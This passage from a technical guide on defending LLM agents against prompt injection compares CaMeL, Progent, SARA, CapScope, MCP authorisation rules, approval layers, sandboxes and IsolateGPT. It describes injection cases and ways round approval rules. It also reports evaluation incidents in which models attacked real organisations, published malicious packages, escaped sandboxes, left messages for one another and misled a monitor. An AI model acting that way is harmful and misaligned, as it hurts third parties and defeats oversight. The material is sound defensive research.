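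Rewording an injection doesn't help much against CaMeL, because the new text comes from the same untrusted source as the old. This makes the AutoDojo result more convincing than a zero on a fixed benchmark. However, AutoDojo's attacker only rewrote injections. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a full test should also include attempts to persuade a user to approve a bad call and attempts to infer private data from the calls the policy allows.

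### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL can prevent a ticket from adding a tool call, but it can't guarantee that an email is accurate. If the model that reads a complaint also drafts the reply, an injection in the complaint can still make the reply promise a refund. CaMeL's stated goals exclude this kind of harm.

The reader can also misuse any private data it receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant whose reader drafts replies. A malicious email could make the reader hide sensitive information in a draft, even if the planner chose every step correctly. The shop's engineer can limit the damage by giving the reader only the ticket and the delivery date, not the customer's full record.

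A framework builder could supply CaMeL's interpreter, but the shop's engineer would still have to write the policies and choose the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL depends on users to write and maintain its policies, and they warn of "user fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, worries that end users might have to think about security policies at all.

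Labels are easy to get wrong. The engineer might label every customer record as trusted, forgetting that customers filled in some of the fields. FIDES would then show the planner any injection in those fields. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so forgetting a single label could have the same effect.

The FIDES evaluation avoided this problem because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A real developer has to choose labels without knowing where the next attack will appear.

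Information can also leak through the pattern of calls. Suppose a program emails the warehouse only when a customer's order is worth more than £500. Anyone who knows this rule and sees the email learns that the order exceeded £500, even if the message doesn't mention its value. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system, one of which used error messages. FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data, because blocking indirect ones would mean refusing most calls after the agent has read something private.

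### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The employee's original request, "Deal with ticket 4182", doesn't suit CaMeL, because the right plan depends on whether the customer needs a replacement, a refund or an apology, and the planner can't read the ticket.

Ma, Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's requests into three kinds by how much they left open. Some requests specify everything, such as a change to a given address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a particular file. The most open requests let the document determine the action, such as completing everything on a to-do list, which makes them the hardest to plan in advance. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded on 87.5% of the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

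In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of fixed plans. They argue that AgentDojo makes planning look easy because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and everyday chores, and all of them require a change of plan. Each task includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

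The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Restricting tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. DRIFT did better because it can revise its initial plan, with a model checking the changes. Three researchers worked on both AgentDyn and DRIFT, but even DRIFT completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

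CaMeL scored zero largely because the benchmark includes only tasks that require a change of plan, and any system that can't change its plan will fail them all. Li, Wen and colleagues also instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. An employee at the shop could approve an unexpected step, but the benchmark didn't measure how much that would help.

They suggest that training may be more practical, because Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, completed 55.0% of the tasks while 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. Narisetty and colleagues also cite an adaptive attack that succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, their own benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads. No defence combined strong security, high utility and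 low delay.

Three of CaMeL's designers, Debenedetti, Fabian and Tramèr, defended such limits in the design patterns paper several months before AgentDyn appeared. They and their co-authors recommend building agents for specific applications and accepting that those agents can't do everything. For an email and calendar assistant, they think it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which actions the agent takes.

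Costa and colleagues defend FIDES's failures in a similar way. Many of the banking tasks it couldn't complete involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is supposed to prevent. They consider most of the failures they examined to be intended.

That defence is convincing when the file comes from a stranger, but less so when the agent needs instructions from a login page or a colleague's runbook. The drawback is also much greater for some kinds of work than others. According to Costa and colleagues, in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

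A support desk can handle many open requests if the reader reduces each ticket to a narrow field, such as `late_parcel`. The shop's engineer could then write a fixed procedure for each common problem and leave the other tickets to the employee. A stranger could still choose the procedure by describing a late parcel, as any customer can.

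## Permissions and approval: limiting what each tool call may do

The shop's tools run with the shop's own credentials, whichever procedure a ticket sets off. `look_up_customer` logs in with a database account that can read every customer's record, and `send_email` uses a key that can send email to anyone. The stranger who opened the ticket has neither credential, but can try to get the assistant to use them.

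### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. An agent with one broad credential fits this description well. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String* that the software around the model holds the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files or records to use them on. They call this "ambient authority", meaning that naming a resource is enough to act on it.

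If the model outputs a call for customer 773120's record, the database confirms that the assistant's account may read customer records and returns it. Nothing checks whether this ticket justified looking up that customer. A stronger password wouldn't help, because the login is genuine.

Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are proxies that connect applications to another company's service, such as a calendar. If a proxy uses one identity for every application, the calendar company may remember that the user once consented and skip the consent screen when an attacker's application requests access. MCP therefore requires such proxies to obtain consent separately for each application, on a page that names the application and lists the permissions it wants.

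### Using the employee's rights

The shop could have the assistant act with the permissions of whoever is using it. A trainee who isn't allowed to see payment details then can't get them by asking the assistant, because the database applies the trainee's permissions to the assistant's request.

Giving an assistant the same rights as the support employee it works for does little to stop an outsider who writes a malicious ticket. The employee can usually look up any customer, so the assistant can too, and the ticket can still misdirect it. The assistant's credential has to grant fewer rights than the employee has. For a single ticket, it might allow the assistant to read one customer's record and write to one address, and expire after fifteen minutes.

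The expiry mainly protects against theft, since somebody who copies the credential from a log has only minutes to use it. The narrow scope matters much more against injections, which do their damage while the credential is still valid. Narrow scope is also harder to arrange, because the shop needs a service that issues a new credential for each ticket and a database that can enforce "only the customer attached to ticket 4182". Many systems can't grant any permission narrower than "may read customers".

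### What MCP requires

MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth 2.1, the draft version of a standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account on another. An authorisation server asks the user for consent and issues an access token, which the client sends with each request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes support for authorisation optional. If a web-based server supports it, the rules tie each token to that server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A server that needs to call another company's service must get a separate token for it and must not pass on the client's. Without these rules, a thief could use a token from one service at several others.

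Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short token lifetimes but does not require them. The OAuth rules do not cover servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output. These servers should take their credentials from the environment, so a key with full access stored there gives the server full access.

Clients should also request only the scopes they need. When a server refuses a call because a scope is missing, the client can request that scope, which the protocol calls step-up authorisation. The new request also includes the old scopes, so that the client doesn't lose permissions it needs elsewhere. This is convenient during a long task, but it tends to increase the agent's authority over time. If the assistant obtains permission to send one email in the morning, it may still have that permission when it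 opens a malicious ticket that afternoon.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several changes made in the July 2026 revision. When a response names the authorisation server that sent it, the client must now check that name against the server it meant to use. This prevents an attacker who runs one authorisation server from collecting codes issued by another. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate. The attack on proxies depends on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets unfamiliar applications register themselves, and the revision deprecated this feature.

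Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the six authorisation changes introduces a fundamentally new concept. The changes mostly help programs confirm which other programs they are dealing with.

The same revision removed sessions, so Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn that teams can no longer rely on the connection to carry context. A server that needs to track a shopping basket between requests now returns an identifier (a handle) and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model supplies that argument, an injection could make it send another user's handle. Servers should tie each handle to an authenticated user and must not treat possession of one as proof of identity.

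Anthropic now lets a company's administrator authorise an MCP connector once for everyone, and employees get access through their existing groups (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Employees don't each have to set up the connector, but if the administrator grants too much access, the whole group gets it.

Even a perfect implementation of these rules would let the stranger's email through, because the email company's server would receive a valid token with the right scope, along with a message the employee never wanted. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an assessment by the security vendor Tigera, says the specification still does not cover authorisation of individual requests.

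### A policy check before the tool runs

The shop can add that check between the model and the tools. When the model outputs a call, the check considers who asked, for which task, on which resource and with which arguments:

```python
def permitted(call, session):
    ticket = session.ticket
    if not session.employee.can_handle(ticket):
        return False
    if call.tool == "read_ticket":
        return call.args["ticket_id"] == ticket.id
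    if call.tool == "look_up_customer":
        return call.args["customer_id"] == ticket.customer_id
    if call.tool == "send_email":
        return call.args["to"] in [ticket.customer_email, WAREHOUSE]
    return False
```

The application fills in `session`, so the model can't change it. The last line refuses every tool the engineer didn't mention. This version of `send_email` can also forward a complaint to the warehouse, unlike the earlier one, which took its address from the ticket's record.

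Handwritten rules suit a support desk with a few common procedures. A general-purpose assistant gets requests that nobody anticipated, so several research groups have a model write a policy for each request.

### Progent: policies that only shrink without approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which did poorly on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, works this way. A model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the list and refuses anything the list doesn't cover. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

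After a tool returns its result, the model may propose a new policy. Progent passes both policies to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to find out whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one refused. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

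In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes an expansion that adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, a change that needs no approval. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the injection works, the model might propose adding `send_email`.

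The solver correctly identifies the Slack tools and `send_email` as expansions. It can't determine which one the user would want, so that decision has to come from elsewhere.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% with no defence to 2.5% when it kept its first policy throughout, and to 1.0% when it updated the policy. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on that benchmark involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

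The 1.0% came from a setting that approved every expansion of permissions, which the researchers chose to represent a careless user. The guarantee that permissions cannot expand without approval gives no protection there, so the result shows how well GPT-4o wrote policies and resisted the injections. Three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates raised the rate only marginally, which is encouraging, but the protection still depends on a model's judgement.

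The researchers also report a 0% attack success rate with manual approval, but no real users took part. They assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never approve money transfers to arbitrary recipients and would spot a malicious address, so 0% is what an ideal reviewer would achieve.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies, and that an injection in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody refuses the harmful expansion of permissions. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses permitted calls, such as one that steers the agent towards a particular hotel. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests.

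Progent preserved utility on AgentDojo but did much worse on AgentDyn. This is probably because AgentDyn's tasks require a change of plan, and a policy written from the first request will often omit a tool that the new plan needs.

Progent is relatively easy to deploy. Developers can add it to a LangChain agent as middleware, which is code that runs between the agent and its tools. Users of a finished product can run it as a proxy instead, but the proxy can't check the product's built-in tools. Companies, developers and users can each add fixed rules that no task policy can override.

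### What prompts a call and what authorises it

An agent often needs to use what it reads. If a user asks it to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to take the file's identifier from a search result. That result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. Both the identifier and the request influence the agent's next call, but the user authorised only the email to Alice.

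*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system based on this distinction. SARA first turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, such as sending one report to one person. A separate model then reads each tool output without seeing the user's goal. It notes whether the text proposes an action and with which arguments, but doesn't have to decide whether the proposal is malicious.

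Once any output has proposed an action, SARA reviews every later call that has side effects. The call must fall within the user's request, follow from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, and have a legitimate source for each argument. If an address first appeared in a suspicious instruction, finding it again in a later search result doesn't make it legitimate. Otherwise, an attacker could make an address pass the review by getting the agent to look it up.

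The researchers tested SARA against nine other defences, including CaMeL, which separates planning from reading.

| Model and benchmark | Benign utility: no defence | CaMeL | SARA | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% | 40.9% | 66.7% | 15.8% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% | 25.3% | 56.0% | 16.1% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
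| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% | 71.7% | 81.2% | 33.3% | 0.28% | 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% | 49.4% | 67.1% | 30.9% | 0.21% | 0.63% |

CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks in three of the four settings, but SARA completed many more tasks. CaMeL also did far better on AgentDyn in this comparison than in the benchmark's own paper, where it completed no tasks. The two tests used different models, and this comparison had 141 legitimate tasks instead of 60, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

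When SARA ran without its final check on arguments, the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini rose to 2.5% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn. Removing the record of successful calls made SARA no less secure, but under attack it completed fewer tasks, by about 10 percentage points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn, because it kept rejecting legitimate values that the agent had found while working on the task. The full system used roughly twice as much input text as an undefended agent.

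SARA's weak point is the model that reads the tool outputs. Until that model reports a proposed action, calls run without the full review, so an injection it misses can pass unchecked. The attacks in these tests used four fixed styles of wording, so the low rates are less convincing than they look. The researchers say that SARA offers no formal guarantee.

"Deal with ticket 4182" would also give SARA little information, because it names no recipient or action. Such a request either authorises almost nothing or leaves a model to guess what the user meant to authorise.

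### Separate permissions for each part of an agent

A coding agent asked to repair a failing program needs permission to edit source files. If it follows an injected instruction, it can use that permission to add a back door. A policy written for the whole task can't prevent this without also preventing the repair.

Bouras and colleagues' system, CapScope, divides permissions among several agents. A model first sees only the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions before any agent reads the files' contents. A coordinating agent then delegates the work, and each helper receives only the permissions for its part. For example, the helper that runs the tests can't edit source files.

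Suppose the test output contains a fake maintenance notice with instructions to replace the key that signs users' login tokens. The helper reading that output may follow the notice and try to edit the file, but CapScope blocks the edit because this helper has no write permission.

The researchers ran five small Python repairs, with injections in five places, three times under each of four arrangements.

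| Permissions | Repairs completed | Runs where the attack succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangerous actions, such as deleting directories or reading secret keys, but made almost no difference. The injected instructions were for ordinary actions inside the project, which no general list of dangerous commands would include.

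With CapScope, the model still requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the permission check stopped all except three of these attacks. Those three came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that text in this file can influence how the coordinator describes a subtask, and so which permissions a helper receives.

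Some of the extra time went to further attempts by the model after CapScope refused a call, but the researchers didn't measure how much each part of the system added. The mean is higher than the usual delay because five runs hit the 15-minute limit; the median was 208 seconds. Two of the seven repair failures happened because the initial prediction left out a permission the repair needed.

The test used one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, on small projects, so larger jobs might need permissions that are harder to predict. CapScope also can't control what an approved command does once it starts. For example, running a project's tests executes the project's code, which an attacker may have written.

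### Two rules for combining tools

People who can't build these controls can still choose which tools to combine. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises those who mix tools from different sources never to combine all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

A single product can contain all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish what it found in a pull request. Willison lists attacks on more than a dozen other products, and says vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way data could get out. Even without an email tool, an agent can leak data in the address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks.

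The shop's support desk needs tickets, but the engineer could break up the combination by removing `send_email` and having the assistant write drafts for the employee to send. The screen that displays the drafts also must not load images from URLs the model wrote.

The trifecta concerns only stolen data. If the assistant could cancel orders, a malicious ticket might make it cancel somebody else's without any information leaving the shop. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers this case as well. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

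- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or some other reliable check. The shop's assistant would therefore need supervision even if canceling orders were the only action it could take.

An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still cause harm. An agent that reads customers' comments and posts public replies, but has no access to private data, has only two of the properties. A comment could still make it post a link to a fraudulent website. Another agent might read tickets and customer records but be unable to act on them. A ticket could make it tell an employee that a manager had approved a refund, and the employee might pay it.

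Neither rule accounts for how much an agent can do. After the engineer restricts the lookup to the ticket's customer and the email to that customer or the warehouse, the assistant still breaks both rules, even though a stranger who fools it can obtain only that customer's record. The rules are more useful as a warning that a combination of tools needs closer attention than for comparing two designs that both break them.

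### What an approval covers

When an agent needs all three properties, the Rule of Two often leaves the decision to a person. How much that helps depends first on what the person sees. In Invariant Labs' demonstrations, one approval dialog hid the stolen key and another left the stolen chat history out of view, so the user had no fair chance to refuse.

The Model Context Protocol sets a better standard for one-click installation of a server on the user's own machine. The client must show the exact command it will run, in full, and get explicit approval. Approval for tool calls should work the same way. For an email, the shop's employee should see the full address and message, and a note if the address came from the ticket and doesn't match the customer's record. That note matters most, because an attacker's address can look ordinary.

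The approval should also apply only to the call the employee saw. Suppose the employee approves an email, the connection fails, and the model writes the call again with a different message. If the framework records only that the employee approved `send_email`, it sends the new message without showing it to the employee. To prevent this, the framework can store the approved tool name and arguments, run only that exact call, and request approval again if anything changes.

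Many approvals cover more than one call. Approving an expansion in Progent permits every future call that fits the new rule, and approving a new OAuth scope permits every action within it for as long as the token lasts. These approvals interrupt the person less often, but the person has to imagine how an attacker might use the permission later.

If the assistant asks for approval too often, the employee soon starts approving out of habit. Suppose it handles 200 tickets a day with three tool calls each. If it asks about every call, the employee sees 600 prompts a day, almost all for harmless calls. If it asks only before sending an email to an address outside the customer's record, and that happens with one ticket in twenty, the employee sees ten.

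Better policies can considerably reduce the number of approval prompts. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But an attack can increase the number again. In 27 of the 34 CapScope runs where the model requested the injected action, it did so repeatedly. A system that asked the user each time would have produced a string of nearly identical prompts, and a user who refused the first few might eventually approve one.

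### OpenClaw with and without an approval layer

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested an approval layer on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute shell commands. They tried 47 attack scenarios with each of six models, all now several months old.

The layer allows known safe commands and checks the rest against patterns that suggest an attack, such as attempts to read private keys. In the strict setting used for the test, it either refuses calls of medium or higher risk or requires a human to approve them. If nobody answers, the layer refuses the call.

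| Model | Blocked without the layer | Attacks that got through | Extra attacks the layer blocked | Blocked with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 8 | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 15 | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 24 | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 34 | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 36 | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 39 | 1 | 19.1% |

The choice of model made far more difference than the layer. The layer helped least with DeepSeek V3.2, which let the most attacks through. It stopped only one of those 39 attacks, compared with half of the attacks that got past Claude Opus 4.6. Shan and colleagues mention several ways around the layer's rules, including encoding commands to avoid its patterns and splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps, which can work because the layer checks each call separately.

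These figures are weak evidence about human judgement, even though the researchers call the layer "human-in-the-loop". The researchers leave tests with human operators to future work, so the results mostly reflect which calls the rules flagged. A real employee might have approved some of the flagged attacks and would never have seen those the rules missed. All 47 scenarios were attacks, so the study doesn't show how many approval prompts an ordinary day's work would produce.

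## Isolating tools from the host and the network

An agent like OpenClaw normally has all of its user's permissions, so an attack that gets past the approval layer can reach the user's files, saved passwords and network connections. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, even if no one has noticed that the command is malicious.

The shop's three tools each do one fixed thing, so they need little isolation. But suppose the engineer also uses a coding agent to repair the shop's website. That agent has to run commands nobody wrote in advance, on a laptop that holds private keys and the customer database password.

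### What a sandbox limits

A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. It makes each request through a system call, and a sandbox restricts which requests succeed.

For the coding agent, the engineer would first limit file access, so that commands can read and change the website's folder but can't see the rest of the disk. Process limits stop a command from inspecting or ending the laptop's other programs, and cap its memory and processor time. The sandbox can also refuse system calls that website repairs never need, such as those that load new code into the kernel, so an attacker has fewer places to look for a flaw. Network rules permit connections only to addresses on an allowlist.

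Developers often keep keys in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts, so a command can read them without opening a forbidden file. The engineer has to start the sandbox without those keys. If the agent needs a key for a service, a small program outside the sandbox can add it to each permitted request. A misled agent could still misuse the service through that program, but it couldn't send the key to somebody else.

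### Containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

| Type | How it separates the agent's commands | What an attacker usually has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel applies extra rules to chosen processes | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The host's kernel gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel, or a gap in the container's settings |
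| Virtual machine | The commands run under a separate kernel on simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware |

Virtual machines generally isolate code better than containers or operating-system sandboxes. Code in a container or sandbox uses the host's own kernel, a huge program in which a single flaw may let the code escape. A virtual machine exposes much less of the host to the code inside it.

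That ranking assumes each one is set up equally well. A virtual machine that shares the engineer's home folder exposes every key in it, so it protects those keys less than a basic operating-system sandbox that hides the folder.

The weaker types are also more convenient. An operating-system sandbox starts almost instantly and can use the programs already on the laptop, while a virtual machine needs its own operating system and more memory. For one-off experiments with agents, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a lightweight isolated desktop that discards its contents when the user closes it.

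No type protects the host from a tool that runs outside the sandbox, as the exposed file-transfer helper in Semantic Kernel did.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If the engineer limits which files the coding agent can access but leaves the network open, an injection can still make the agent upload anything it is allowed to read, including the website's source code and any passwords in it. The injection can also make the agent use the connection to attack other people.

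The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the second problem in July 2026, while testing how well seven models could hack simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and according to AISI's *Incident Report*, none tried to break out. But AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

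In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that targeted real people and organisations or otherwise went outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found out because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

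The virtual machines protected AISI, as intended, but did not protect the maintainer. AISI now requires a reason before it gives an evaluation internet access, and is building monitoring that can block actions during a run.

Limiting network access but not file access leaves different risks. Suppose the coding agent can connect only to the site where the shop stores its code, but can read and change any file on the laptop. An injection could make the agent upload the private keys to that site, delete the engineer's documents, or alter a program that the engineer later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

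A list of permitted addresses also controls only where data goes. A rule that permits all of GitHub, for example, lets the agent post to a stranger's project as well as the shop's. A narrower rule would permit only the shop's own repository.

A permitted service may have wider access than the sandbox does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes test sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could use an internal service to install software. That service could reach the internet, and models exploited flaws in it to get out of the sandboxes and to leave messages for one another. If the engineer puts a package server on the allowlist, the server becomes part of the boundary and needs its own limits.

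### When a local connection comes from a stranger

Programs on the same computer often communicate through localhost, an address that refers to the computer itself. Developers tend to trust these connections because an outsider on the internet can't normally make them, but an agent that browses the web can do so on the outsider's behalf.

In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw of this kind in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for its AutoGen agent framework. AutoGen Studio could start MCP servers on the developer's machine, and three mistakes let a web page control that feature:

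- The software accepted connections only if they appeared to be local. That check is reasonable for a person's browser, but the agent's browser ran on the same machine, so a page it opened could pass.
- The software skipped its usual login check for MCP connections. Its designers expected the code that handled those connections to do the checking, and nobody had written that part.
- Whoever made the connection could specify which program to start, and no allowlist restricted the choice.

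Microsoft's researchers tested this with an agent that summarised web pages. The developer only asked for a summary, but when the agent opened a page the researchers had written, AutoGen Studio used the developer's account to start a program they had chosen.

The maintainers fixed two of the three mistakes directly. MCP connections now go through the normal login check, and they no longer carry the details of the program to start. A separate request stores those details on the server under a random identifier, and the server rejects any connection with an unknown identifier.

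The flaw existed only in AutoGen Studio's development code on GitHub. Microsoft confirmed this by inspecting the published package, which doesn't contain the MCP feature. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the development code during a limited period were exposed.

Many developers also run databases and debugging tools on their laptops without passwords. Microsoft recommends requiring a login even for local services, and running the browsing agent as a different user or in a container or virtual machine. Separating the agent in one of these ways helps only if the network rules also stop it from reaching the developer's local services.

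### Test environments that were only described as closed

In 2026, Anthropic's models reached the internet without having to break out of any isolation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that three Claude models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth case.

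An outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. Each prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on, and neither company knew.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python users install software from. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

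The prompt's false description probably contributed. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that everything was simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July, but by September it had changed its mind and written that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

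To test this, Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. A more accurate prompt might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5.

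The model's reasoning also misled a monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A firewall would have blocked the connection regardless of the model's reasoning, because it permits or refuses connections by fixed rules.

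These models had instructions to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would misbehave. But ordinary agents also need somebody to enforce the boundary and check that it works, because describing it to the model does neither. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

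Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow connections only to the model, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

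Under the new rules, a prompt should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. This instruction remains accurate if the configuration is wrong, but it still depends on the model obeying.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since all four cases came from one supplier. A shop that rents its sandbox from a cloud company similarly depends on an outside supplier. The shop's engineer can test the sandbox from inside by trying to open a forbidden address and read a forbidden file, and can repeat the test whenever the settings change.

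### Isolating tools from one another

A sandbox around a whole agent doesn't separate the tools inside it. In Invariant Labs' demonstrations, one tool's description changed how the model used another because the model read both together. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each outside tool, which it calls an app, its own process, memory and copy of the model.

A central program called the hub receives the user's request. A model in the hub chooses the apps and decides what data each one needs. The apps can't contact each other directly. Ordinary code in the hub relays every message between them, and nothing written in a message can change what that code does.

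Each app has to declare the format of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives. The software can check a date or a number automatically and drops any message in the wrong format. Free text is harder to check, so the user has to approve it. To help the user decide, the hub adds a warning if the exchange wasn't in the plan it made before any app ran.

In one test, the user asked for the cheaper of two taxi services, and one service's app contained an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. Without isolation, the attack succeeded. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model running that app, and that model never handled the rival's fare.

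Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system without isolation. On the system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, while on IsolateGPT 7.6% got as far as a permission prompt, which always included a warning. The researchers didn't test how real users would respond, so the attack success rate on IsolateGPT could be anywhere from zero to 7.6%. The warnings also depend on the hub's model, which reads the apps' descriptions. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted those descriptions, so a poisoned one that passed review could still affect the hub's plan.

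IsolateGPT completed as many of the app tasks as the other system, but it took longer.

| Type of request | Requests tested | Mean time without isolation | Mean time with IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

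The paper emphasises that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of requests. That figure is accurate but flattering, because 42 of the 103 requests used no app. Requests took about twice as long where isolation between apps matters. In a sample of requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

These times exclude waiting for a person to approve permission requests, because the researchers approved every request automatically. But they also started each app from scratch for every request, and an app that was already running would respond faster. The tests used GPT-4, so the absolute times are out of date.

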